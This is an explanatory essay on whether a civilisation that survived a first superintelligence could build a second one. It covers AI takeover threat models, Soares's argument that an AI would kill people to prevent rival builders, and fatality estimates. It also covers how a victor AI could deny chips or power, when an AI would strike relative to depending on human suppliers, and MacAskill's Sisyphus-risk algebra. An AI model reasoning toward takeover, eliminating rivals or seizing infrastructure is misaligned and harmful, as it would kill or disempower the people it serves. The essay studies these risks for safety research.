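# Could a civilisation that survived its first superintelligence build another, and would its safety lessons last?

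## Ways of surviving a first superintelligence, and what building a second would take

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and research. No such system exists, but researchers have written a great deal about what would happen if one did. Most of them treat its arrival as a one-time event, in which people either die or permanently lose control of their future, or survive and are no longer in danger. People might also outlive the first superintelligence without keeping it, and they or their descendants might later try to build another. It is an open question whether they could succeed, and whether they would still have anything they had learned about making the first one safe.

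One argument for treating the survival of superintelligence as a single event is that an AI takeover would be permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) studies "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans and without their help. Growiec and Prettner expect that once such a system controls the main decisions of an economy, humans could not regain control, because machine capabilities would grow so much faster than human ones. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right on the "first critical try". The paper sets out the possible outcomes as a tree with four forks: whether TAI arrives (probability p₁), whether it takes over (p₂), whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and, if they do not, whether it resists correction when they later go wrong (p₄). The probability of doom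 is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, which is about 19% if each of the four probabilities is 50%. The economist Charles Jones models the danger as a one-off risk, whereas Growiec and Prettner allow the harm to come long after the takeover. But no branch of their tree returns to the first fork, so it does not cover a civilisation that survives one TAI and then builds another.

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible futures into four kinds: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In a future of recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers, perhaps many times.

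### Terms

Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. Growiec and Prettner hold it to a stricter standard than the training that reduces unwanted answers from today's chatbots. In their sense, the goals of an AI acting on its own must fit the long-run flourishing of humankind and stay open to correction as people learn more about the world and as the AI changes itself.

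A trained AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Producing the weights takes training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Survivors who found intact weights and working machines might therefore have a second superintelligence almost at once, while those who found neither would have to repeat the training.

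"Generations of AI" can mean successive models within one continuing civilisation, whose makers still have the previous model. Growiec and Prettner use it this way when they describe the AI industry's main plan for alignment, in which each generation of automated researchers helps to train a slightly more capable successor. It can also mean the AIs that people build before a collapse and the AIs that their descendants build after it, perhaps centuries later and with no working copy of the earlier ones. A run is one passage of a civilisation through the period in which it builds superintelligence, and a rerun is a later passage after a collapse.

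*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines collapse as a "large and persistent decline" in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilisation. The definition has no numerical threshold, and anyone applying it must name the functions that matter, measure their loss and say what would count as restoring them. Extinction is much narrower and means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and showing that AI could wreck the world's institutions is not enough to show that it could kill everyone.

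Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it is permanent. Societies might stay poor and disorganised for centuries and still be able to recover, so failure to recover by a given date does not show whether they ever will. A collapse counts as an existential catastrophe, a category that also includes extinction, only if recovery becomes permanently impossible and humanity loses most of its potential as a result. Two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one spares knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild. Building a second superintelligence would take more than recovery in this sense, which does not require today's technologies. A civilisation could recover fully, with cities, laws and medicine, and never again make an advanced computer chip.

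### Five routes

AI systems might try to seize control and fail. RAND, a US research organisation, ran a crisis exercise on a similar scenario, in which participants advised the President after a cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies, militaries and society. Even winning such a fight could be very damaging, because it would take place inside the systems that keep a modern society running, and defenders might have to cut networks or destroy electronics themselves. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that failed attempts could kill many people, and that the danger grows with the number of separate rogue AIs because it becomes more likely that at least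 one would benefit from something like a pandemic. But a takeover can only be defeated if some people survive, and they would probably still have governments, many engineers and a damaged but recognisable industrial base. Copies of the defeated system's weights may also survive.

A takeover could instead succeed and leave people alive. Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be roughly a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 35% of people would die in the cases short of extinction, so around half of everyone alive would die in expectation. The extinction estimate is not far higher because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough. Redwood Research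 calls these notes speculative and low-effort, and one reader replied that he could not put the chance of AIs caring "even a little bit" above 10–15%.

An AI with only a faint preference for human survival might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. Even if it treated people better, it would control the power stations and data centres, so they could build a second superintelligence only if the AI allowed it, lost control or went away.

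Growiec and Prettner consider something close to that last case under the heading "The TAI Stops Working". They suggest that the AI might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without pursuing the goal it was built for, a failure known as wireheading, or that it might expect the future to be bad by its own measure and switch itself off. By then, humans would depend on it to stay alive and would no longer understand its technology. Robotic factories and specialised computers that only the AI could operate or maintain would have replaced human-made machines. People would have to rebuild with their own physical and mental labour, and might fall back to primitive technology amid widespread violence. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether this would be an existential threat, since that depends on the state of the world when the AI stops. An AI that failed in this way on its first day, before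 taking anything over, would do no such harm. An AI that withdrew, for instance by leaving Earth, would presumably have much the same effect as one that broke down.

They do not calculate how far output would fall, but their model of the economy indicates what the fall would depend on. In a fully automated economy, output is

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)).

The first term inside F is hardware, which grows with the stock of machines, K (α is a scaling factor). The second is software, the thinking that directs the hardware. It equals the technology level A multiplied by the sum of human thinking, hN, and computer thinking, ψχK. Here N is the number of people, h is their average skill, χK is the amount of compute and ψ is the efficiency of its algorithms. Hardware and software are complements, so machines with nothing to direct them produce little. If the AI stops, ψχK falls to zero and software drops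 to hN/(hN + ψχK) of its former level. During the boom the stock of machines grows much faster than the population, so this fraction shrinks every year, and a society that had relied on its AI for fifty years would lose a far larger share of its output than one that had done so for five. This calculation understates the loss because it holds A fixed, which assumes that people could go on using technology they had stopped understanding.

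In the mildest scenario, an aligned superintelligence serves people well until a war or a pandemic destroys it. This requires that the AI either cannot prevent such disasters or lacks the authority to. Growiec and Prettner list global nuclear war and the release of a lethal bioweapon among the dangers that might build up during AI-driven growth if the AI's values were fixed before anyone recognised the problem. They also note that, even under a perfectly friendly AI, a small and constant risk of extinction from other causes, m per year, gives humanity an expected lifespan of 1/m years. The same arithmetic applies to a disaster that destroys the data centres but spares some of the people. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the expected wait is a thousand years, which is short for a species. A nuclear war would wreck power plants and factories and kill the people who run them, while a pandemic would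 kill the staff but leave the buildings standing. Either way, the survivors would remember that the AI had made their lives better and would have good reason to want it back.

Finally, a superintelligence, or something close to one, might do something terrifying, but its operators might shut it down before civilisation collapses. Such an event is a warning shot, a harmful or alarming episode that falls short of final catastrophe and could prompt a change of course. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, advises people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI to use accidents to win one. A near miss leaves all the equipment and experts in place, so a second attempt, belonging to the same run, could follow within months unless people decided against it.

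### What a second attempt would need

A second attempt needs five things at once. It needs energy and industry, which means large-scale electricity and the mines, chemical plants and machine shops that support it. It needs computing hardware, salvaged or new. It needs both recorded knowledge, such as files, books and any surviving model weights, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that people cannot fully write down. It needs organised people, meaning specialists and a state or company able to feed, pay and direct them for years. Finally, someone who controls all these resources has to want to build a second superintelligence.

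How much of each would be enough is uncertain. Cappelen and colleagues cite scaling laws, the finding that the accuracy of language models improves predictably as developers spend more computing power on them. On that evidence, a poorer society would still get a model, but a weaker one. They also report the opposing view, that general intelligence will take a new architecture and not just more computing power. In that case, knowledge would matter more than the number of chips. The second AI would not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. They argue that millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of an economy and its weapons could also threaten humanity's survival.

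The routes damage these requirements very unevenly. The entries below are rough judgements about the typical case.

| Route | Energy and industry | Computing hardware | Knowledge | Organised people | Will to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed takeover | Damaged | Damaged, partly by the defenders | Mostly kept | Strained | Weakened by fear |
| Takeover that leaves people alive | In the AI's hands | In the AI's hands | Fades over generations | Only as the AI permits | Of little use |
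| AI stops or withdraws | Standing but unusable | Standing but unusable | Mostly lost already | Out of practice, perhaps at war | Uncertain |
| Aligned AI lost in a war or pandemic | Wrecked by war, idle after a pandemic | Wrecked by war, decaying after a pandemic | At risk with the experts | Badly damaged | Strong |
| Near miss without collapse | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact | Weakened, perhaps to the point of a ban |

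The columns are not independent. A war that destroys power stations also kills engineers, and people who cannot feed themselves will not keep a chip factory running, so multiplying five separate probabilities would give the wrong answer. The table also suggests that survivors are likely to want a second superintelligence most where the first one treated them well, but there they may have little left to build it with. After a near miss, they would have everything they need to build one but might not want to.

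There are three competing views of what would happen after a civilisation survived its first superintelligence. The first is that whoever or whatever emerged in control would permanently decide who may build anything afterwards. The second is that survivors would sooner or later face the same danger again, an added exposure called Sisyphus risk. The third is that people who had been through such an experience would refuse to repeat it. Which view is right depends on four questions: whether the physical means for a second attempt would remain, whether the knowledge of how to build AI could be lost, how long societies keep acting on the memory of a disaster, and whether safety lessons from one AI hold for the next.

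## The view that there will be no second, because the first decides who may build

Whoever controls a superintelligence has a reason to stop anyone else from building one, because a second could take away what the first has gained. If the controller is strong enough and lasts, there will be no second superintelligence, whatever the survivors know or want. In the hostile version, the controller is the AI itself, and it kills the people who might build a rival. In the benign version, an aligned superintelligence, or the governments that own it, keeps others from getting the technology and prevents the wars and plagues that could destroy it.

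### The argument from rival builders

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on AI risk, gave the hostile version in 2023 in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The post asks why an AI that was indifferent to people would bother to kill them. One answer is that living things contain energy it could use, and would freeze anyway once it enclosed the sun to collect the light. Soares adds a reason that would apply even if the AI had no use for human bodies, which is that the people who built it could build a competitor. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

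1. People who have built one superintelligence could build another if left free.
2. The new one could threaten the existing one, even if people alone could not.
3. The existing one does not care whether people live, so it will remove the threat in whatever way costs it least.
4. Killing everyone costs less than watching everyone for ever, or than making everything it owns able to withstand a rival.
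5. It can kill everyone without destroying itself.

If all five hold, nobody survives. Soares does not state the last premise, but the argument needs it. The argument also implies that the better people are at building superintelligence, the more reason the first one has to kill them, so the survivors of a hostile AI would tend to be people it considered harmless. Survivors who still had a working chip factory would probably be alive because the AI was defeated or because it had some concern for them.

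Just after a takeover, people would still know how to build a superintelligence, but it is less clear that this would endanger the AI. One reader of Soares's post argued that a superintelligence would be far better than humans at designing its own successors, so humans working without AI help could never catch up. In that reader's view, the AI should worry more about whether its successors would share its goals. Another reader replied that the AI could face both problems. The first reader conceded that human efforts might matter if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the human level, because the AI could not then get far ahead.

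Much of this disagreement is about timing. An AI that has only just overtaken its makers and runs on a few data centres has good reason to fear another laboratory's training run. Once it has spent decades building its own industry, any newcomer would have far too little hardware to compete. The AI therefore has the strongest motive to kill people when it is least able to kill everyone. Another of Soares's readers pointed out that, in many of the worlds where an all-powerful AI eventually appears, a weaker one will already have tried to wipe out humanity and failed. In those worlds, people survive the first AI and go on to build the one that decides who may build.

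Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes on deaths from AI takeover drew a similar dispute in the comments. One reader argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to fear missiles, sabotage or a competing AI, and that releasing an engineered virus, once it had enough robots, would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt answered that an AI could instead gain power slowly, and that killing people early would add risk and provoke a stronger response. He cited *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the killing at the end makes almost no difference to the AIs' chances of taking over. He also noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Critics replied that coup leaders usually want a population to rule or foreign customers to trade with, and an AI might want neither. This makes the coup comparison weak evidence, but the point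 about gradual takeover does not depend on it.

### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the premise that an AI would be indifferent to people in a long reply under Soares's post. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Like Greenblatt, he thought sparing people would use so few of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough to save them. He guessed that killing them would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Humanity routinely spends more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on things it hardly cares about. He therefore argued that Soares should have asked whether an AI would have even a weak preference for sparing people.

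Christiano also answered the point about rivals. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. He did not explain how he reached these numbers, so they only indicate the scale he had in mind. He accepted Soares's reasoning for weak AIs, which might find it hard to make sure that humans were no threat without killing them. But he thought war between AIs was more likely to cause human extinction, because an AI that seized resources a few days sooner could end up with a much larger share.

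Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. This weakens his own argument about rivals, since whatever people built next would be less of a threat to an AI with such a lead. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace people with an improved imitation, which he did not count as letting them live. An imitation designed to suit the AI would presumably not build a competitor.

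Redwood Research breaks down Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction by cause, which shows how much the fear of rivals could contribute. The largest part, 15%, comes from industrial expansion, with people dying as a by-product of what the AIs build. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive would not be enough. It might fail if the AIs were impatient, if they were in an industrial race with one another, or if they never acted on so minor a preference. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. A stronger motive, which he considers 30% likely, would improve the odds a little.

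Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction from an active wish to kill people, or to change them so much that they might as well be dead. He adds 5% from the takeover itself, in the cases where industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The 5% includes killing people to keep power, which is the kind of killing Soares's argument is about. Even if fear of a rival were the only reason for such killing, it would account for no more than about a fifth of Greenblatt's total. But he also expects takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, which could easily include most of the people able to build a rival.

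Many readers thought Greenblatt too hopeful. One objected in a comment on the Redwood Research notes that an AI could prefer a world with people to the same world without them and still sacrifice them for an extra galaxy. A month's delay might lose it a galaxy, which is enormous but a tiny fraction of what it could reach. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share was in absolute terms. He argued that people often care this way, and that few would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics saw no reason to expect the same of a trained AI.

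He later became somewhat more pessimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on human survival, and perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity. He relied more on the possibility that other civilisations would offer the AIs something in return for sparing people. Another reader's estimates implied that about 89% of people would die in expectation after a takeover. None of these figures comes from an experiment, and the gap between 50% and 89% is mostly due to different guesses about what AIs would want.

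### What a victor that spared people would have to control

A victor could prevent a rival in other ways. One reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI could destroy all human technology but spare the people, since eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon. Most of them would die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains for food. Another reader thought that an AI could run several superintelligent police officers for every human, using little energy compared with what it takes to keep that human alive. Soares had argued that people would work hard to evade any such monitoring, which would make monitoring them harder than killing them. But his objection applies most strongly to a victor that tries to detect every plan. A victor could instead reliably deny people just one of the five requirements for a second attempt.

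Chips would be the easiest input to deny. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, says leading processors have one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few important companies at each step. An AI that seized or destroyed a small number of factories could stop production everywhere, and the chips already in use would wear out. Electricity would be a useful second check, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat that is hard to hide.

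Research would be much harder to control, since people can do some of it with pencil and paper. Continued research would also weaken the other controls over time, because better methods might let builders use fewer or older chips. A victor that relied on limiting computing power would have to keep lowering the limit or confiscate nearly every computer. It would also need to find surviving copies of earlier models' weights, which fit on ordinary disks.

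People living under such a regime could still build houses, farms, engines and hospitals. Writers disagree about whether they would be confined to a primitive life. Soares considers it unlikely that humanity would survive but remain stuck for ever in the solar system with low technology, while one of his critics replied that an AI could spare people both restrictions using few of its resources. But even a kind victor might ban people from building a superintelligence. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one reader imagined humans meeting a weaker alien species and thought we would respect its wishes to some degree but probably not let it have a superintelligence.

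The view that there will be no second superintelligence therefore does not require human extinction, but if humans survive, it depends on the first superintelligence staying in power. If that AI later broke down or left, nobody would enforce the ban. People would then be free to build another, but they would no longer know how, because the AI had kept them away from chips and research.

### An AI that kills its suppliers

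An AI that killed everyone too soon might also destroy itself. AI Impacts makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. People run the power stations that supply today's data centres, and people make the spare parts. Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, so a stock of evenly mixed ages would lose between a seventh and a fifth of its chips each year. Much of the skill needed to replace them is in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

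AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might work all this out for itself, but argues that it could not be sure without trying, and that people would notice it practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice a hidden goal. Robots with hands as good as ours would still have to learn each trade. The AI could try to persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but they are numerous and scattered across the world. It might also not care about its own survival, although an AI with no long-term goals would have little reason to seize power.

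A reader of the post agreed that an AI would need a habitable Earth for more than zero days, but said the interesting question was how many more. He thought the post missed obvious ways to lessen the problem because it made no attempt to solve it from the AI's side. The criticism is fair, since an AI that expected to need chip engineers for ten years could keep them and kill other people, or stockpile spare parts before it acted. The post's argument suggests that an immediate massacre would be foolish, but it doesn't show that people would be safe once robots had learned their jobs.

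The first AI's suppliers are also its most dangerous potential rivals, because the engineers who make its chips could make them for another AI. While the AI depends on them, it has reason to keep them alive and watch them closely, and if people manage to overthrow it in that period, they will still have the factories. Once machines have taken over the work, the AI can do without people, and human skills begin to fade. If the AI attacked too early and missed some of its targets, its own hardware would gradually fail, and the survivors would have lost most of the specialists who could replace that hardware. They would be free to build another AI but might be unable to for a very long time.

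### The permanent guardian

In the benign version, the guardian would have to keep stopping rivals and preventing disasters indefinitely, although no human government has lasted more than a small fraction of the time required.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution might last that long. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values unchanged, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. This would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time.

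Human institutions drift partly because their founders die. Successors have their own values, and they disagree about what a constitution means in cases its drafters never imagined. A digital mind can be copied exactly, so an institution could store an AI that understood its founding values, or an emulation of a founder's brain, and consult a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose.

Stored data decays, but error correction can repair it. The simplest scheme keeps three copies in different places, compares them regularly and corrects any bit that differs from the same bit in the other two. If each copy of a bit has a small independent chance ε of flipping between checks, the system restores the wrong value only when at least two copies flip, which happens with probability of about 3ε². If ε is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the probability falls to about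 10ε³, or one in a hundred million billion. Adding more copies reduces the error further and takes few resources.

The institution would also have to enforce its rules. A human ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders and who eventually retire and are replaced. AIs could do this work without a new generation taking over. The institution could test them against the stored original and reset any that had drifted, and AIs of different designs could check one another. Finally, the institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger, and copies spread widely enough to survive a local disaster.

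Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. The scheme also assumes that someone has already learned to give an AI the intended values. Comparing copies corrects faults that arise independently in each copy, but it would preserve a mistake that was present in the original. Growiec and Prettner's worry about values being fixed before anyone notices a problem applies fully here.

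Preventing every setback would also be harder than enforcing a ban on rival superintelligences. For the ban, a guardian would mainly have to recognise and stop large computing projects, whereas preventing every setback would require it to anticipate wars, engineered diseases and accidents of kinds that nobody has yet seen, including any that might destroy the guardian itself. It could enforce the ban for centuries and still fail to prevent one of these.

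One signatory of a public call to ban superintelligence objected that the first country or countries to build it would stop all others from doing so, just as the early nuclear powers created treaties against the spread of their weapons. The United States and China might offer other nations money and technology to cooperate, and use force against those that refused. Unlike nuclear treaties, which limit only a means of destruction, a monopoly on superintelligence would limit the means of invention, so its owners could hold back technical progress in the rest of the world for ever. A reader replied that this assumed a superintelligence would obey its owners or care about the borders between them.

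The nuclear comparison also raises doubt about whether such a monopoly would last. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons despite the existing powers' efforts to stop them. A superintelligence might enforce a ban far better than inspectors and sanctions have, but only if its owners gave it the authority to act inside other countries. The guardian would therefore provide security largely through the same confinement that the objectors fear.

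The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the guardian argument is too optimistic about how quickly and completely such a system would take charge. On that argument, the world is either safe or lost after superintelligence. He considers it plausible that several governments or companies would control superintelligences while remaining rivals, with weak global coordination and no system that all of them trusted. AI might help detect new diseases but also make biological weapons cheaper, and it might make crises between states escalate faster. He thinks a stable guardian that everyone trusted to overrule national governments is possible, but that there could be many opportunities for very large mistakes in the first few decades.

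MacAskill asserts this more than he argues for it, as one sympathetic reader remarked. But the guardian argument also needs support, since it has to explain how rival powers would accept a single authority before any of them made such a mistake. MacAskill grants that a world with fewer holders of superintelligence would probably have fewer ways to collapse, but warns that a malevolent or incompetent monopoly could be terrible. Another reader added that trying to create a monopoly could itself cause the disaster. A nuclear-armed government that saw a rival about to gain permanent control might attack first, even if it believed the rival's AI would be benevolent, because its leaders would rather keep their own power.

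## The view that survivors would have to face the same danger again

If no guardian takes charge, people could align their first superintelligence, live well with it for years and still lose it in a war or a plague. Their descendants would then have to industrialise, develop advanced AI and align it all over again, and this time they might fail. MacAskill calls this danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill. He defines it as the extra existential risk from possible catastrophic setbacks, meaning disasters that return civilisation to a level of technology it had at least 100 years earlier.

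MacAskill set out the idea in December 2025, in a draft about rerunning the "time of perils", the period when humanity can destroy itself and has not yet made itself secure. He posted it as work in progress on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. He said he had gone from the basic idea to the draft in about a day by using AI wherever he could. The algebra is easy to check, but the probabilities are mostly illustrative and he gives little evidence for them.

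The argument makes disasters that stop short of extinction look worse. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that civilisation would very probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million alive. He put the chance of regaining today's technology at well over 95%. That seemed to make such disasters far less important than extinction for the long-run future. But a civilisation that regains today's technology also regains the ability to build dangerous AI, so confidence in recovery is a reason to expect a second attempt.

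### One setback

Let p be the probability that the first run ends in existential catastrophe. If it does not, let q be the probability that a setback follows, and let p₂ be the probability that the rerun ends in existential catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen in the rerun, people must survive the first run, suffer a setback and then fail, which has probability (1 − p) × q × p₂. The total is therefore

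P = p + (1 − p)qp₂.

The second term is Sisyphus risk. If the rerun is as dangerous as the first run and p is small, the term is roughly qp, so a 10% chance of a setback raises the total risk by about a tenth.

MacAskill takes his value for p from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at one in six, or about 17%. If q is 10% and p₂ is also 17%, Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the total rises to 18.4%. Ord's estimate matches p only roughly, because it covers a fixed hundred years and a run could be much shorter. If the calculation includes only the risk from AI, which Ord puts at 10%, Sisyphus risk adds 0.9 points.

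The formula assumes that civilisation always recovers. A 5% chance that it never did, which is more than MacAskill allows, would raise the total in the 17% example by only another third of a percentage point. About three quarters of the added danger would still come from cases in which civilisation recovered.

For some causes of disaster, the indirect danger is larger than the direct one. Ord gives nuclear war about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. MacAskill supposes that there is also a 5% chance that nuclear war causes a setback after superintelligence arrives, and that the rerun carries a 10% risk. This adds 0.5%, five times the direct risk. For engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at about 3.3%, a 10% chance of a setback and the same rerun risk would add one percentage point, less than a third of the direct risk. The proportional increase is larger for nuclear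 war because it is much more likely to wreck a civilisation than to kill everyone. New Zealand and parts of South America would probably escape both the bombs and the worst of the cold that followed. A pandemic would probably also miss some people, such as submarine crews, remote islanders and researchers in Antarctica, but Ord considers it a much greater threat to everyone's survival than nuclear war.

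One reader pointed out that this view gives climate change very little extra importance. A superintelligence would almost certainly solve it, so a collapse caused by climate change would probably come before the first superintelligence existed. That would delay the first time the civilisation faced the danger, but it wouldn't make the civilisation face it twice.

In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord supposes that a world that has come safely through the transition to superintelligence is worth V, and that the transition carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. A world that still has to go through it is then worth 0.9V. A setback after the transition would therefore reduce the world's value by a tenth, even if everyone expected a full recovery. Ord thinks the effect is modest at these numbers but large enough to take into account.

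### What counts as a setback

The 100-year threshold is a poor guide to whether people would have to repeat the danger. If they aligned a superintelligence and a disaster 150 years later set them back by a century, they would still have the technology of fifty years after alignment, including aligned AI. One reader made this point. If the disaster came only five years after alignment and set them back by ten, they would lose aligned AI. Another reader, Owen, thought ten-year setbacks were more likely than century-long ones and could force people to repeat much of the time of perils.

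The first reader suggested defining a setback without reference to years, as a disaster that destroys every aligned superintelligence a society has. This definition would include many smaller disasters that MacAskill's leaves out. It would also exclude some enormous ones, such as a war that killed most of humanity but spared one aligned system and the machines it ran on.

Owen added that with smaller setbacks, it matters exactly what people have lost. If a war destroyed every large data centre but spared the universities and chip factories, a rerun could begin within a few years, and the people who aligned the first superintelligence could work on the second. If the war also killed the experts and ruined the factories, their descendants might not begin for centuries and would probably have a harder time. A single value of q obscures this difference, because the most likely setbacks may also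 lead to the safest reruns.

MacAskill's draft was also inconsistent about when the first run ends. It placed the end at "robust existential security", for example a stable, aligned superintelligence together with reasonably good global government. A reader objected that this was much harder to achieve than human-level AI, and that a civilisation that had reached it would be much harder to set back. MacAskill agreed. He said the run should end when people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence, which he expected to happen before they had good global government. He partly blamed the AI he had used for drafting, because he often found that it let concepts shift in meaning. He also acknowledged that alignment can be partly solved, and that losing half a solution would be a serious loss too.

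If people solve alignment while governments are still rivals, q could be substantial. If they establish good global government first, they would have more time for the harder parts of alignment and fewer reasons to go to war afterwards. One participant in the discussion thought it was quite uncertain which goal people should pursue first.

The 10% that MacAskill uses for q is a guess, and one reader thought it too high once robots can do most human work. Robots do not catch diseases or depend on farms, and a handful of AI systems could hold the practical expertise of almost every trade, so a plague would have to strike before robots reached that stage to cause a collapse. Another reader hoped that settlements in space would make it very unlikely that all of civilisation would collapse at once. Others replied that these could take a long time to become self-sufficient, even with superintelligent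 help. One of them calculated that civilisation could double its energy use about 40 times before it needed to expand beyond the solar system, and that this many doublings might take decades even with explosive growth. Robots would also offer little protection in a nuclear war, which would destroy machines as well as people.

### Repeated setbacks

A civilisation that collapses once could collapse again. In MacAskill's second model, every run has the same three possible endings. It ends in existential catastrophe with probability p, in a setback with probability (1 − p)q, and in lasting safety with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Let E be the probability that an existential catastrophe eventually happens. A setback puts people back where they started, so they face E again:

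E = p + (1 − p)qE.

Moving the terms with E to one side gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The expected number of runs, N, follows from the same reasoning. There is always one run, and with probability (1 − p)q a setback leads to N more, so N = 1 + (1 − p)qN, or

N = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The eventual risk is therefore the risk of one run multiplied by the expected number of runs.

If p is Ord's 17% and q, the chance of a setback, is 10%, civilisation can expect 1.09 runs, and the eventual risk is 18.5%, hardly more than in the model with one setback. Repetition adds much more risk when setbacks are common. If p is 10% and q is 50%, the expected number of runs is 1.8 and the eventual risk is 18%. If q is 90%, these rise to 5.3 and 53%. As q approaches 100%, catastrophe becomes almost certain for any p above zero, because nearly every run that avoids catastrophe leads to another run with the same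 risk.

The model also indicates whether people should concentrate on making each run safer or on preventing setbacks. Write D for 1 − (1 − p)q. Differentiating E gives

∂E/∂p = (1 − q)/D² and ∂E/∂q = p(1 − p)/D².

A small reduction in q therefore lowers the eventual risk more than an equal reduction in p only if p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. This requires q to exceed 75% when p is 50%, 84% when p is 20%, and 91% when p is 10%. Lowering p usually does more because it makes every run safer, whereas lowering q helps only by avoiding extra runs. The table shows the drop in eventual risk from lowering p by one point, divided by the drop from lowering q by one point.

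| Risk in each run (p) | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 75% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The numbers fall as p rises towards 50%, so someone who becomes more worried about the first run should also give more relative weight to preventing setbacks. MacAskill finds this counterintuitive.

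One reader doubted that equal reductions in percentage points were the right comparison. Doubling spending on alignment research, for instance, might be more likely to cut a risk by some fraction of its size. Under the same formula, preventing setbacks looks better when the cuts are equal fractions. Cutting q by a given fraction does more good than cutting p by the same fraction once q exceeds 1/(2 − p), which is about 53% when p is 10%. But if both are 10%, cutting p still does ten times as much good.

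MacAskill also concludes that if serious dangers remain after superintelligence arrives, donors who want to protect the long-run future have more reason to save some of their money until then. A reader replied that an aligned superintelligence would probably create so much wealth that these savings would hardly matter, and that a collapse which destroyed the new wealth would probably destroy the savings too. This objection seems right for ordinary investments, but it would not apply to a shelter or an archive built to survive a collapse.

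### Whether a rerun would be more dangerous

The repeated model gives every run the same risk, but MacAskill doubts this is realistic. Survivors might have worse governments, or too few resources to rebuild easily. They might inherit dangerous technologies without the habits of caution that had developed around them. But the disaster might also lead them to build more careful institutions, and some knowledge of what had gone wrong might survive.

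MacAskill guesses that the rerun would be more dangerous, because he thinks present-day society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. He argues from regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If today's society is better than most at handling such risks, the society that eventually replaces it will probably be worse. He illustrates this with a 5% risk in the first run, a 10% chance of a setback and a 20% risk in the rerun. Sisyphus risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2 percentage points, about 40% as large as the risk in the first run.

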